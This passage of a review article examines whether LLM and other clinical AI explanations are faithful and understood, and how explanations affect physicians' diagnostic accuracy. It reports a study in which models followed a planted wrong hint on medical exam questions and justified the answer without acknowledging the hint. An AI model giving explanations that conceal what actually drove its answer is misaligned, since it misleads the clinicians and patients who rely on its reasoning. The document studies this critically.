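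Across all models, 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed. The figure was 19.2% for symptoms (30 of 156) and 31.8% for anatomical findings (54 of 170), with tests, diseases and treatments in between. Bolla and colleagues advise clinicians to be cautious about explanations that rely on symptoms. The difference may also have come from the questions, because an exam case often lists several symptoms that point the same way, so removing one matters less than removing a single distinctive heart defect. The researchers also sorted the concepts with fixed rules, which could misclassify complex ones.

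More surprisingly, correct answers had a lower average score (0.212) than wrong ones (0.398). Bolla and colleagues suggest that models reach many correct answers through shortcuts and then justify them with plausible clinical language. Overlapping evidence could produce the same pattern, because a model can still diagnose an easy case with five typical signs when any one of them is removed.

Unstable answers are another possible cause. When the researchers asked each question ten times without changing it, OpenBioLLM gave its usual answer in only 73% of runs. The remaining 27% or so almost matches its faithfulness score of 0.28, and the score does not subtract changes that would have happened anyway. Models also tend to be less stable on questions they get wrong. Bolla and colleagues found that the more consistent a model's answers were, the lower its score (a rank correlation of −0.466).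 They read this as a warning that a consistent model may have a stable shortcut, but random changes of answer would produce the same pattern.

McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, dealt with this problem by sampling every original and altered question 25 times. They scored faithfulness from −1 to 1, based on whether the concepts that most affected the answer were also the ones the explanation presented as important. On MedQA, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.17 for faithfulness with 92% accuracy, while the much smaller LLaMA-8B scored 0.29 with 44% accuracy. This agrees with Bolla and colleagues that accuracy does not indicate faithfulness. But the result comes from 20 questions, and the confidence intervals are so wide that the order of the models could be due to chance.

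There is firmer evidence that two models can agree on a diagnosis but give different reasons. In the study by Bolla and colleagues, pairs of models chose the same answer 81.2% of the time, but the concepts they cited overlapped by only 8.8%. Differences in wording may explain some of this gap. Still, a hospital that uses a second LLM to confirm the first should not assume that both found the same evidence.

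### Planting a hint

Besides removing a stated reason to test whether it mattered, researchers can add a hint to look for influences that the explanation leaves out. Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to the same 100 questions, sometimes with the right letter and sometimes with a wrong one, and asked the model for two to four sentences of reasoning. They then used software to search the reasoning for any acknowledgement that the model had used the hint.

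| With a wrong hint | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (without any hint) | 26% (91%) | 20% (89%) | 13% (87%) |
| Chose the answer in the hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Acknowledged the hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

For most questions, ChatGPT-5 and Gemini followed the hint to a wrong answer they would not otherwise have given, and justified that answer without mentioning the hint. Claude acknowledged the hint about half the time, but followed it 80% of the time whether or not it acknowledged it. When the hints were correct, the software found no acknowledgements by any of the three models.

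The hint test gives the study's clearest evidence of unfaithful explanations, because the cause of the changed answer is known. However, companies train these models to follow instructions, and a model might reasonably treat a line that states the correct answer as reliable information. The software could also have missed subtle acknowledgements of the hint, although it agreed with manual checks. The test shows that an explanation can leave out a decisive influence, but not how often this happens in real use, where most questions contain no hint. The closest clinical equivalent might be a referral letter with a wrong suspected diagnosis, which an LLM could adopt and then support with findings from the record.

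A subtler influence, the position of the correct answer, had little effect. Afolabi and colleagues showed the models three sample questions whose correct answer was always B, followed by a question whose correct answer was not B. The models wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases. No explanation mentioned the position of the answers, but this left out little because the position had hardly influenced the models. Earlier work had found LLMs more susceptible to answer order. Afolabi and colleagues suggest that newer models may be more robust or that the MedQA questions were too easy for the problem to appear.

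### Editing the model's written reasoning

A third test changes the model's written reasoning but not the patient's data. For example, if a model writes that a mass is in the right lung and then answers yes to "Is the mass on the right?", researchers can change "right" to "left" in that reasoning and see whether the answer becomes no. Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, did this with LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, two medical models that read images and text. They gave each model 1,000 questions about radiology images, about half of them with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.

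The result depended on how the researchers presented the edited text. When they supplied it as outside evidence, LLaVA-Med's answer followed the edit in 33.3% of the cases where it should have changed. When they inserted the text as if the model had just written it, the figure rose to 73.5%. MedGemma's figure rose from 55.9% to 61.6%. Both models followed changes between left and right less often than any other kind of edit, which is worrying for radiology.

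With the stronger version of the test, the written reasoning did affect most answers. This is compatible with the low figures from the removal tests, because a model can use its written reasoning to reach an answer even when that reasoning includes findings whose removal from the question would not change the answer. But even if a model follows edited reasoning, its original reasoning may not fully describe how it read the image. The stronger test also requires testers to control the words the model continues from, which Bhowal and colleagues could do only with models whose weights are openly available.

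### What physicians and lay people could judge

Afolabi and colleagues also asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate the three models' answers to 30 questions from r/AskDocs, an online forum where the public asks for medical advice. Each person rated all 90 answers on scales from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written them.

| Rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
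|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay people: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay people: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Lay people: clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |

Physicians rated the three models clearly differently on accuracy and completeness, but lay raters trusted all three about equally. For ChatGPT-5, the answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand (correlations of about −0.37). Lay trust rose with physicians' accuracy ratings for Gemini (correlation of 0.47) but hardly at all for ChatGPT-5 (0.03) or Claude (0.12). Each correlation comes from only 30 answers, and the lay raters were about 25 years old on average, so other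 patients might respond differently. The researchers limited the length of Claude's answers, which may have lowered its completeness score.

Afolabi and colleagues call the physicians' ratings assessments of faithfulness, but the physicians rated logic, accuracy, completeness, urgency and harm, none of which shows how the model reached its answer. A physician who gives a rationale 4 out of 5 for logical consistency has judged its plausibility, and could not tell if a hidden hint had determined the answer.

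### Turning numbers into prose

A faithful explanation can be unusable, as a full list of a network's weights would be. A short attribution is easier to read, but it can accurately describe what influenced the model and still be irrelevant to care. One intensive-care nurse, for example, had no use for length of stay. Developers therefore increasingly ask an LLM to rewrite attributions as a paragraph, but the rewriting can add errors.

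In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) studied a model that estimated whether people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years, using information such as memory tests, brain scans and spinal fluid. Many patients lack some of these tests, so software has to fill the gaps. Kamalov took 307 people with complete records, hid up to four kinds of test, and calculated how much credit SHAP-style attributions gave to the hidden tests. On average, the hidden tests received 12% to 23% of the credit, depending on how the software filled the gaps. With four kinds of test hidden, the share rose to 28–45%.

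The same could happen to the woman with the cough. If nobody had measured her CRP, the software might insert the average value for other patients, and the chart might then show a bar for CRP. Kamalov counts such a bar as unfaithful, since a test that nobody did provides no information about the patient. In another sense, the bar describes the model correctly, because the inserted value affected the estimate. Either way, a doctor who reads the bar as evidence about this patient will be misled.

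Four LLMs then turned the attributions into 51,200 short reports. When the instructions did not say which tests were missing, the three smaller, openly available models mentioned the gaps only 48% of the time. Naming the missing tests raised this to 88%. In a closer check of 50 reports by these models, 27 contained at least one error, such as saying that a factor raised the risk when it had lowered it, or getting the patient's sex wrong. Another LLM checked these reports first, and a memory clinic physician confirmed all its annotations.

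The fourth model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, made only two of these errors of direction in 4,228 statements. Two other Claude models did the checking, so an independent judge would make the result more convincing. Sonnet was much less reliable when stating whether a missing test would change the assessment. With no special instructions, only 17% of these statements were correct, compared with 82% when it filled in a fixed template. The figure reached 99.9% when software checked each statement and sent false ones back for revision. But the software did this by restoring the hidden result and running the model again, which a hospital could not do for a patient who had never had the test.

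### Validation, explanation and what a clinician can check

Some researchers conclude from problems like these that explanations are the wrong safeguard. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current methods are unlikely to support decisions about individual patients, because a reader often cannot tell whether an explanation of one prediction is sensible and has to rely on intuition. They instead recommend thorough validation across many different populations to show that a system improves outcomes and does not harm particular groups. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* cautions against requiring explanations of black-box systems, because in practice those explanations would come from a second method applied afterwards. *To explain or not to explain?* adds that clinicians may mistake a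 correlation for a cause.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) accept many of these criticisms in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, but reply that the problem depends on the type of data. When a heat map marks a kidney, nobody knows whether the network recognised the kidney or something else in the same place, because single pixels have no meaning. A patient's glucose level has a clear meaning, so if an explanation attributes the prediction to glucose, a clinician can look at the value and consider whether that makes sense. She may also distrust a prediction because the explanation treats a worrying laboratory result as harmless. Doctors already weigh conflicting evidence this way, for example when a scan suggests an infection but the blood markers are normal.

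The same reasoning gives some value to explanations that are not the model's own. Suppose an LLM adds a rationale to the pneumonia estimate, citing fever, a raised CRP and shadowing in the right lower lung. A doctor can check all three findings by taking the woman's temperature, reading the blood result and looking at the X-ray. If they are present, they support pneumonia no matter what the model used. If she has no fever, the doctor has found an error in the rationale. The doctor can assess the rationale like a colleague's argument, without knowing what first suggested pneumonia.

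This kind of check can support the decision about one patient, but it is little help in deciding whether to trust the model with the next one. Suppose the estimate really depended on the word "PORTABLE" in the corner of the X-ray. The doctor would confirm the three findings, treat the woman correctly and trust a faulty model more than before. The next patient might have a portable X-ray and healthy lungs, and the LLM might describe shadowing that isn't there. A careful radiologist would notice the error, but a patient or a doctor who cannot read X-rays would not. The value of a plausible but unfaithful rationale therefore depends on whether its reader can check it independently and takes the time to.

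Validation could catch the fault if the test patients came from hospitals that use portable machines differently. Even if the error rate is well known, validation cannot show which of a hospital's patients the system has misdiagnosed. Cinà and colleagues argue that developers don't have to choose between validation and explanation, and should always validate a system thoroughly. They add that clinical trials are slow and expensive and often include unrepresentative patients, so an explanation that exposes an implausible model before a trial could save effort. Such an explanation must be faithful, because a developer looking for a fault has to know what the model relied on.

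*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites a study of 112 clinicians and developers that found a similar division of interests. Developers prioritised understanding the model, while clinicians cared more about whether its output was clinically plausible. This is a problem for the framework by Lago and colleagues, which tests explanations for consistency, then for plausibility and faithfulness, and only then for usefulness to medical experts. A method that faithfully showed a model relying on text in the image background would score badly on plausibility and might never reach the experts who could recognise the fault.

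For some tasks, developers can avoid the conflict by using a model simple enough to read, such as the short list of weighted rules that Dutch clinicians saw in their interviews. The model is then its own explanation, so the explanation cannot misrepresent it. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, treats such models as one of three responses to opacity, alongside explanations added afterwards and reliance on a system's proven record. Cinà and colleagues recommend a readable model whenever possible and note that some, such as one that predicts stroke, have matched the accuracy of more complex models. A short list of rules seems less likely to work for reading X-rays, where single pixels have no meaning on their own.

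## Tests of whether explanations are understood

An explanation can describe a model faithfully and still mislead a reader who misunderstands it. In a review by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues, about half of the studies of understanding had people rate their own understanding instead of testing it. Such ratings can be too high. Baer and colleagues cite earlier work in which people often thought they understood more than they could show on a test.

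Test questions vary in what they demand of the reader, as these examples for the woman with the cough show.

| Type of question | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most influential factor | Which finding raised the estimate more? | The raised CRP |
| Changed patient | What would the estimate be if she had no fever? | 0.30 |
| Meaning of the result | Is 0.60 her risk of having pneumonia now or of getting it later? | Having it now |
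| Content of a text | Which blood marker was raised? | CRP |

A reader can name the most influential factor by finding the longest bar, without knowing what the bars measure. It is harder to predict how the model's estimate would change if one of the patient's symptoms were different. For example, a model might estimate 0.60 for a patient with a fever and 0.30 for the same patient without one, while the fever's SHAP bar is 0.20. A reader who reads the chart accurately and subtracts 0.20 from 0.60 will wrongly predict 0.40.

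### Three explanations of a cancer risk

QCancer is an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of various cancers from symptoms and medical history. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Vivek and colleagues (2024) tested explanations of its estimates on just under 100 members of the general public and 69 medical students in the UK. Each participant read about four invented patients whose symptoms suggested stomach or oesophageal cancer. Two of the patients had an estimated risk below 2% and two had a higher risk. The researchers asked participants to imagine being the patient's doctor, so even the members of the public were not judging their own risk.

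All participants saw SHAP charts for two of the patients. For the other two, half saw occlusion values in a chart and half saw them in a written list. Both methods compared the patient with a healthy 40-year-old of the same sex, and every explanation came with a short description of what its percentages meant.

One of the invented patients was a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, loss of appetite and difficulty swallowing. QCancer estimated her risk at 31.9%. According to the occlusion text, difficulty swallowing increased this risk by 30.793%, meaning that QCancer would have estimated about 1.1% without that symptom. The other listed increases were 28.743% for age, 22.111% for indigestion, 17.675% for smoking and 11.287% for loss of appetite, while her body mass index lowered the risk by 2.164%. These figures add up to about 108% because occlusion counts combined effects more than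 once, which will confuse readers who expect them to add up to 31.9%.

Participants rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it. The table shows how much higher they rated the occlusion formats than the SHAP chart. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Format compared with the SHAP chart | Understanding, public | Understanding, students | Trust, public | Trust, students |
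|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion chart | +0.10 | +0.51 | +0.33 | +0.57* |
| Occlusion text | +0.79* | +0.67* | +0.44* | +0.23 |

Both groups felt they understood the occlusion text better than the SHAP chart. Among the public, average ratings were 6.57 for the text, 5.67 for the SHAP chart and 5.62 for the occlusion chart, so switching from SHAP to occlusion made almost no difference when both were charts. The students gave the occlusion chart (6.81) and the text (6.73) similar ratings, both higher than the SHAP chart (6.18). Only about half of the 69 students saw each occlusion format, so the study could easily have missed a real advantage of the occlusion chart. The students also trusted the occlusion chart more than the SHAP chart, which a preference for text cannot explain.

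When Rago and colleagues combined the two occlusion formats, occlusion scored higher than SHAP on both ratings in both groups. They suspect that much of this advantage came from the text, but they could not check because the study had no SHAP text. They think a full description of SHAP in words would be incomprehensible to most people, and a simplified one would be unfair to the method. But developers already use LLMs to turn SHAP values into paragraphs, as in the brain tumour system XMorph, so a comparison with a simplified text would still have been useful.

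### Scores on the QCancer questions

To test understanding, Rago and colleagues asked participants what a percentage in the explanation meant and offered four answers:

- the change in predicted risk if the factor returned to its baseline value (correct for occlusion)
- a representative importance of the factor, based on different combinations of the other factors (correct for SHAP)
- the portion of the predicted risk associated with the factor
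- the average predicted risk for patients with that value of the factor.

Someone guessing at random would be right 25% of the time. The reported odds convert to about 32% correct for SHAP and 25% for occlusion among the public, and 24% for SHAP and 39% for occlusion among the students. Only the students' result for occlusion was reliably better than guessing, and neither group did significantly better with one method than with the other. The people who rated the occlusion text as clearer therefore showed no sign of understanding its numbers better, even though the right definition had been on the previous page.

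Rago and colleagues acknowledge that the test may have been too hard. The answers were abstract, and one of the wrong ones, the third, was close to a reasonable reading of a SHAP chart. When the baseline risk is near zero, each SHAP value is roughly a portion of the patient's risk, so a participant who understood this could have chosen the third answer and scored zero. The low scores show that people couldn't recognise a formal definition, but some may have understood the explanation well enough for practical purposes.

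Participants also had to name the most influential factor. The figures below are the percentages of correct answers.

| Format | Public, higher-risk patients | Public, low-risk patients | Students, higher-risk patients | Students, low-risk patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 80.8% | 45.5% | 92.8% | 69.6% |
| Occlusion chart | 85.1% | 57.4% | 84.4% | 87.5% |
| Occlusion text | 88.5% | 90.3% | 94.6% | 89.2% |

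Members of the public gave wrong answers about half the time when they read charts about low-risk patients, compared with one time in ten when they read text. This is the largest gap between formats in the study, but Rago and colleagues treated the question as an attention check and did not test the gap statistically. Part of the cause was that all the low-risk charts used the same scale, which made the SHAP bars especially short and hard to compare. A better scale might fix this, so the result applies to charts with small bars rather than to charts in general.

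Rago and colleagues cite a study by Szymanski and colleagues in which lay users preferred visual explanations to written ones but were more likely to misinterpret them. The two studies found different preferences, but in both, lay readers made fewer mistakes with text.

### People who underrated their understanding

*Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (Ngai, Bradbury and Homm, 2026) compared self-reported and tested understanding in the same people. The 15 participants used a web page that estimates the risk of type 2 diabetes. It showed the estimate beside the population average, along with the model's accuracy and a chart of the factors behind the result. Participants could change the age, weight and smoking status and see how the estimate changed. They used sample data but treated the result as their own.

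After exploring the page, participants rated their understanding of its parts from 1 to 5. The researchers also interviewed them and scored their understanding. Of the nine people with both sets of scores, six scored higher in the interview than they had rated themselves, and eight did so on questions about the inputs they could change. One person greatly overestimated their understanding.

This is the opposite of the overconfidence that Baer and colleagues describe, but the evidence is weak. Ngai and colleagues had only nine participants, too few for a statistical test, and did not attempt one. They recruited classmates, lab-mates and relatives, most of whom had a background in science or technology. The comparison is also valid only if a researcher's score of 4 means the same as a participant's rating of 4. If the researchers marked generously, or the participants rated themselves modestly,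 the participants would seem to underrate their understanding even if they had judged it correctly.

The interviews revealed gaps in understanding that were not visible in the average scores. One participant didn't know what "T2D" (type 2 diabetes) stood for. Some were unsure whether the percentage meant they might already have diabetes or might develop it later, and one asked whether it covered the next ten years or a whole lifetime. Another said the accuracy figures were hard to interpret without knowing what the risk referred to. A person could compare their risk with the average and name the factor that raised it most, yet still not know whether the result meant they were already ill. The patient who thought a depression risk of 100 meant she had passed had a similar problem. In both cases, a sentence beside the number could have prevented the confusion.

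### Rewritten notes and eye reports

LLMs can simplify medical language, and readers usually like the result. *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations* (Lamb, 2026) evaluated Patiently AI, an app that uses GPT-4o to rewrite clinicians' notes for an adult, a teenager, a child or a carer. The app does not diagnose or explain an AI's prediction, so a reader can understand its text without understanding any model.

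In an online survey, 54 people read five invented notes, each beside the app's version. They answered 11 questions about facts in the notes, such as which medicine was new or when the next appointment was due. They got 583 of 594 answers right, or 98.1%. Lamb did not measure how well people understood the original notes alone. Participants could have found the answers in either version, so they might have scored 98% without the app. Two-thirds had been to university, and the questions were easy enough that there was almost no room for improvement. A fairer test would give some people only the original notes and others only the rewritten ones, then ask both groups the same questions.

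Each participant compared five pairs. They preferred the app's version in 189 of 270 responses (70%) and the original in 56. Preference for the app's version was weakest for the two notes rewritten for a child and a teenager, perhaps because the adults in the survey found that style unsuitable for themselves.

A rewritten note can also be easy to understand but misleading. Fifteen reviewers, including doctors, a pharmacist and medical writers, each checked ten of the app's texts against the original notes. They raised a safety concern in 19 of 150 reviews. In eight of these, the text made a condition sound less serious than it was, and in six it added advice that was not in the note. Five reviewers objected to a reassuring text for a carer about falls caused by low blood pressure on standing. Questions about medicines and appointments would not show whether a text had reassured a reader too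 much.

*Explainable neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence for automated interpretation of corneal topography* (Wang and Qin, 2026) describes a system that looks for early keratoconus, a disease in which the cornea becomes thin and irregularly curved. The system combines image analysis with a map of medical knowledge about the cornea, and two LLMs turn the result into a report for the doctor and a simpler summary for the patient. Twenty patients rated their comprehension and trust straight after the consultation, giving an average of 4.6 out of 5.

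That figure is self-reported and combines trust with understanding, so a patient who trusted the summary completely but understood only part of it could still have given high marks. The patients had also just seen a doctor, who may have explained the result better than the summary did. Wang and Qin asked no questions to test understanding, such as whether keratoconus rules out laser eye surgery. The lay people who rated LLM answers for Afolabi and colleagues also judged how easy the answers were to understand, but were not tested on them.

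### Satisfaction and trust

Ratings of satisfaction and trust measure understanding even less directly, and an explanation can improve either the ratings or understanding without improving the other. In 2021, researchers at Michigan Technological University published two experiments in which psychology students played patients with stomach trouble. A simulated system called MediBot first gave them the most likely diagnosis, which was wrong, and corrected it to coeliac disease several weeks later in the scenario. In the first experiment, each of 80 students received either no explanation, a tutorial on how MediBot makes diagnoses in general, or a chart and text justifying each decision.

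The students who saw a justification for each decision were more satisfied, especially when the diagnosis was in doubt. The tutorial, a global explanation, did not improve satisfaction during those weeks. But at the end, the students who had seen it agreed more strongly than the others that MediBot was eliminating diseases systematically and that they understood why it had changed its diagnosis. These were still students' own ratings, and the tutorial had told them in advance that the most likely diagnosis can be wrong. Even so, if the researchers had measured only satisfaction, they would have concluded that the tutorial was useless.

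In the second experiment, with 113 students, a written justification alone did not make them significantly more satisfied than no explanation. Adding charts or examples of similar cases helped, but only while the diagnosis was changing. Once MediBot had found the right disease, students were about equally satisfied with or without an explanation. The QCancer study found a preference for text, but its text was a list of numbers with a reference value for each, while MediBot's was a narrative without charts. These formats are too different to support a general rule about whether text works.

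Trust can even fall when a system gives reasons. In *Generative AI in healthcare*, Wang, Legg and colleagues (2026) asked 98 UK adults without medical training to imagine describing symptoms to ChatGPT. In half the cases ChatGPT made the diagnosis, and in the other half it commented on a doctor's diagnosis. The researchers wrote all the answers themselves. Some included a reason, some a confidence of 81%, and some neither. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5.

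| ChatGPT's answer | Trust when it made the diagnosis | Trust when it explained a doctor's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| With a reason ("why") | 2.66 | 3.14 |
| With 81% confidence | 2.85 | 2.89 |
| With neither | 2.85 | 2.75 |

Giving a reason raised trust when ChatGPT was explaining a doctor's diagnosis and lowered it when ChatGPT was making its own. Wang and colleagues recommend leaving out detailed justifications when an AI gives a diagnosis. This advice goes too far, because the diagnoses ChatGPT made with reasons were diabetes and pregnancy, while those it made without reasons were chickenpox and eczema. People may have found a diagnosis of eczema easier to believe.

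The reasons also differed. When it diagnosed diabetes, ChatGPT said little more than that the disease can cause the symptoms the patient had described. When it explained a doctor's diagnosis of sleep apnoea, it referred to the monitoring the patient had undergone and suggested lifestyle changes and possible treatment. It also introduced itself as "your personal doctor" in one role and "your healthcare assistant" in the other, which could have affected trust regardless of any explanation. The experiment did not measure understanding. If participants trusted ChatGPT less because they noticed how little reason it gave for diagnosing diabetes, the explanation was useful.

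### Understanding enough to refuse a diagnosis

BEUC, the European consumer organisation, wants legally required explanations to help people challenge decisions. An explanation of the model gives a patient only part of what she needs to do this. She has to know what the result means and which facts about her it depends on. She has to be able to tell whether any of those facts is wrong or missing, and whether correcting it would change the result. She also needs to know what else could explain her symptoms and what might happen if she refuses treatment.

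Suppose the hospital's record wrongly says that the woman with the cough had a fever. Her SHAP chart would show that fever had counted towards the estimate, and she could object that she never had one. She could not see from the chart that correcting the record would lower the estimate to 0.30, well below the alert threshold of 0.50, but a sentence like those in the QCancer occlusion text would include this information. Researchers could test this kind of understanding by planting an error in some participants' records and counting how many people notice it and say how it matters. They would also have to count objections to correct records, since rejecting every diagnosis shows no more understanding than accepting every one.

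These studies test parts of this ability. Rago and colleagues checked whether people could find the main factor and define the percentages, but they did not insert errors or ask whether anyone would challenge the estimate. Lamb tested whether readers knew what a note contained, which is necessary but not sufficient for questioning it. Baer and colleagues had participants predict a simulated AI's decisions. A patient would need this skill to work out the effect of a correction, but the task was not medical.

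The diabetes study came closest to testing whether people understood the explanations, partly by accident. When participants changed the weight or smoking status, the model's output sometimes made little sense to them. One saw the risk rise as the weight fell. Another noticed that smoking had no effect and said this "makes me less confident". A third planned to look up the effect of weight afterwards. They had reason to be suspicious, because the page changed the weight but left related values such as cholesterol as they were, so the model could be given combinations unlike those in its training data.

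These participants questioned the model because it contradicted what they already believed. One said they would trust it more if it behaved as they expected. The same tendency could lead patients to reject a correct diagnosis that surprised them or accept a wrong one they expected. Ngai and colleagues did not test whether people could tell these situations apart. They suggest that a page should explain any result that seems to defy common sense.

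It is unclear how many other studies have tested whether people can challenge a diagnosis. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues sorted their 82 studies by six purposes of explanation, including supporting decisions (50 studies) and assessing what a system can do (24). Contesting a decision was not one of the six. The closest was a single study in which health experts inspected a model and could remove parts they considered problematic. Patients usually cannot change the model and can only ask someone else to review the diagnosis.

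## Experiments on physicians' diagnoses

The most direct test of an explanation is whether physicians diagnose more accurately with it, because a physician can understand an explanation and still make the wrong diagnosis. In a typical experiment, physicians diagnose cases whose answers the researchers already know, sometimes with AI advice, and the researchers count the correct diagnoses.

### What a fair comparison needs

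Many experiments compare doctors working alone with doctors who see a prediction and an explanation. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, for example, 20 physicians predicted whether patients' lung cancer would stay under control, first alone and then with a model's prediction and a SHAP explanation. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65%, but the prediction alone might have caused this increase. To isolate the effect of the explanation, researchers need a condition in which doctors see only the prediction. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, calls for this comparison and for another condition that also shows the AI's uncertainty.

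Researchers also need to score right and wrong advice separately. Suppose doctors assess 100 patients and the AI is right about 80 of them. Its explanation makes the doctors follow it more often, whether or not it is right.

| Correct diagnoses | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (80 patients) | 68 (85%) | 76 (95%) |
| AI wrong (20 patients) | 12 (60%) | 6 (30%) |
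| All 100 patients | 80 | 82 |

With the explanation, the total number of correct diagnoses rises by two, but the doctors now misdiagnose 14 of the 20 patients the AI got wrong, up from eight. At a hospital where the AI is right about only 60 patients in 100, the same percentages would give 75 correct diagnoses without the explanation and 69 with it. An explanation that only makes doctors follow the AI more often can therefore look helpful or harmful depending on how accurate the AI is.

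Wrong advice can make physicians much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

However, a doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as the AI may have reached it independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw a wrong suggestion gave that diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations. When the AI generated a wrong suggestion but didn't show it, physicians still gave that diagnosis in 19 of 47. The difference was not statistically significant.

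Researchers can ask doctors for a diagnosis before showing them the AI's advice, to see whether they change their minds or already agreed with it. But doctors who have committed to a diagnosis may be reluctant to change it. If the explanation always comes last, doctors' answers may also improve because they looked at the case again rather than because the explanation helped. Assigning each experimental condition to a separate group of doctors avoids these problems, but it needs more participants, and one group may happen to contain better diagnosticians.

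### Heat maps and marked regions

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether heat maps protect clinicians from a faulty model. The 457 participants, all US hospital physicians, nurse practitioners or physician assistants, judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused patients' respiratory failure. Each clinician was due to assess two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased model. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and the table shows the change from that figure in percentage points.

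| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps did about two points better than those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so heat maps may have helped modestly, but they fell well short of undoing the harm done by the biased model.

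*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a University of Michigan article by Malcom and Smith, describes a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps gave clinicians a clue to this bias by highlighting irrelevant signs such as low bone density. But a reader can miss a fault that a heat map exposes. A coloured patch over bone might look like an imprecise mark on the lung, whereas a highlighted word such as "PORTABLE" is obviously irrelevant. Heat maps may also do little to help software detect errors. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports that they added almost nothing to confidence scores for this purpose.

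In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, most of them still in training, to tell glioblastoma, the most aggressive type of glioma (a brain tumour), from lower-grade gliomas on 25 MRI scans. The surgeons judged each scan first on their own, then after seeing the AI's prediction, and again after seeing a heat map. The researchers had compared 16 methods of making heat maps and used the most faithful one.

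The surgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw the heat map. The gain from the heat map was not statistically significant. The AI alone scored 88.0%. The surgeons changed 44 of 759 decisions after seeing the prediction and 13 after seeing the heat map, nine correctly and four incorrectly.

By the same counts, these surgeons made far more errors by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice. When the surgeon was wrong at first and the AI was right, the surgeon switched to the right answer in 36 of 94 decisions (38%). When the surgeon was right at first and the AI was wrong, the surgeon kept the right answer in 42 of 50 (84%). The heat map hardly changed either kind of error. With it, the surgeons' wrong answers fell from 58 to 54 where the AI was right and from 47 to 46 where it was wrong.

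Jin and colleagues attribute this to information missing from the heat maps, such as which feature of the tumour the AI had found and why it suggested a particular grade. The order of the questions may also have contributed, since the surgeons had already answered twice before they saw the heat map.

In 2022, researchers at Johns Hopkins University compared two other formats in an experiment with 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was right on six of the X-rays. One group saw boxes around the suspicious areas, and the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease. The researchers called the typical X-ray a global explanation, although it is closer to a similar case than to information about the whole model.

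When the advice was right, physicians made the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with the typical X-ray. When it was wrong, they were correct 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with the typical X-ray, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians who saw boxes also accepted advice more quickly, whether or not it was right. The boxes may have worked partly by making physicians more compliant, as in the hypothetical example. No physician saw the prediction alone, so the experiment can't show whether either format was better than no explanation. It also couldn't test faithfulness, because radiologists made the explanations by hand and there was no real model behind them.

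A more recent experiment did include a prediction-only group. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians identified genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. Some saw only the AI's predictions and probabilities, while others also saw heat maps and a relevance score for each part of the face. Participants found the support useful, especially when it agreed with their own reasoning, but it had limited effect on their diagnostic performance.

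### Four groups of radiologists

A large language model can explain in words what a heat map doesn't show. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested three formats of written explanation on 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, typing the diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. The cases came from a teaching series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

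The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group of 24 had no AI advice, and the other three saw advice that GPT-4 had written in different formats:

- The standard output was GPT-4's reply to a plain request for a diagnosis. It gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation.
- The list, known in medicine as a differential diagnosis, named the five likeliest diagnoses in order, with a short justification for each.
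- The step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, gave one diagnosis and set out the findings that led to it.

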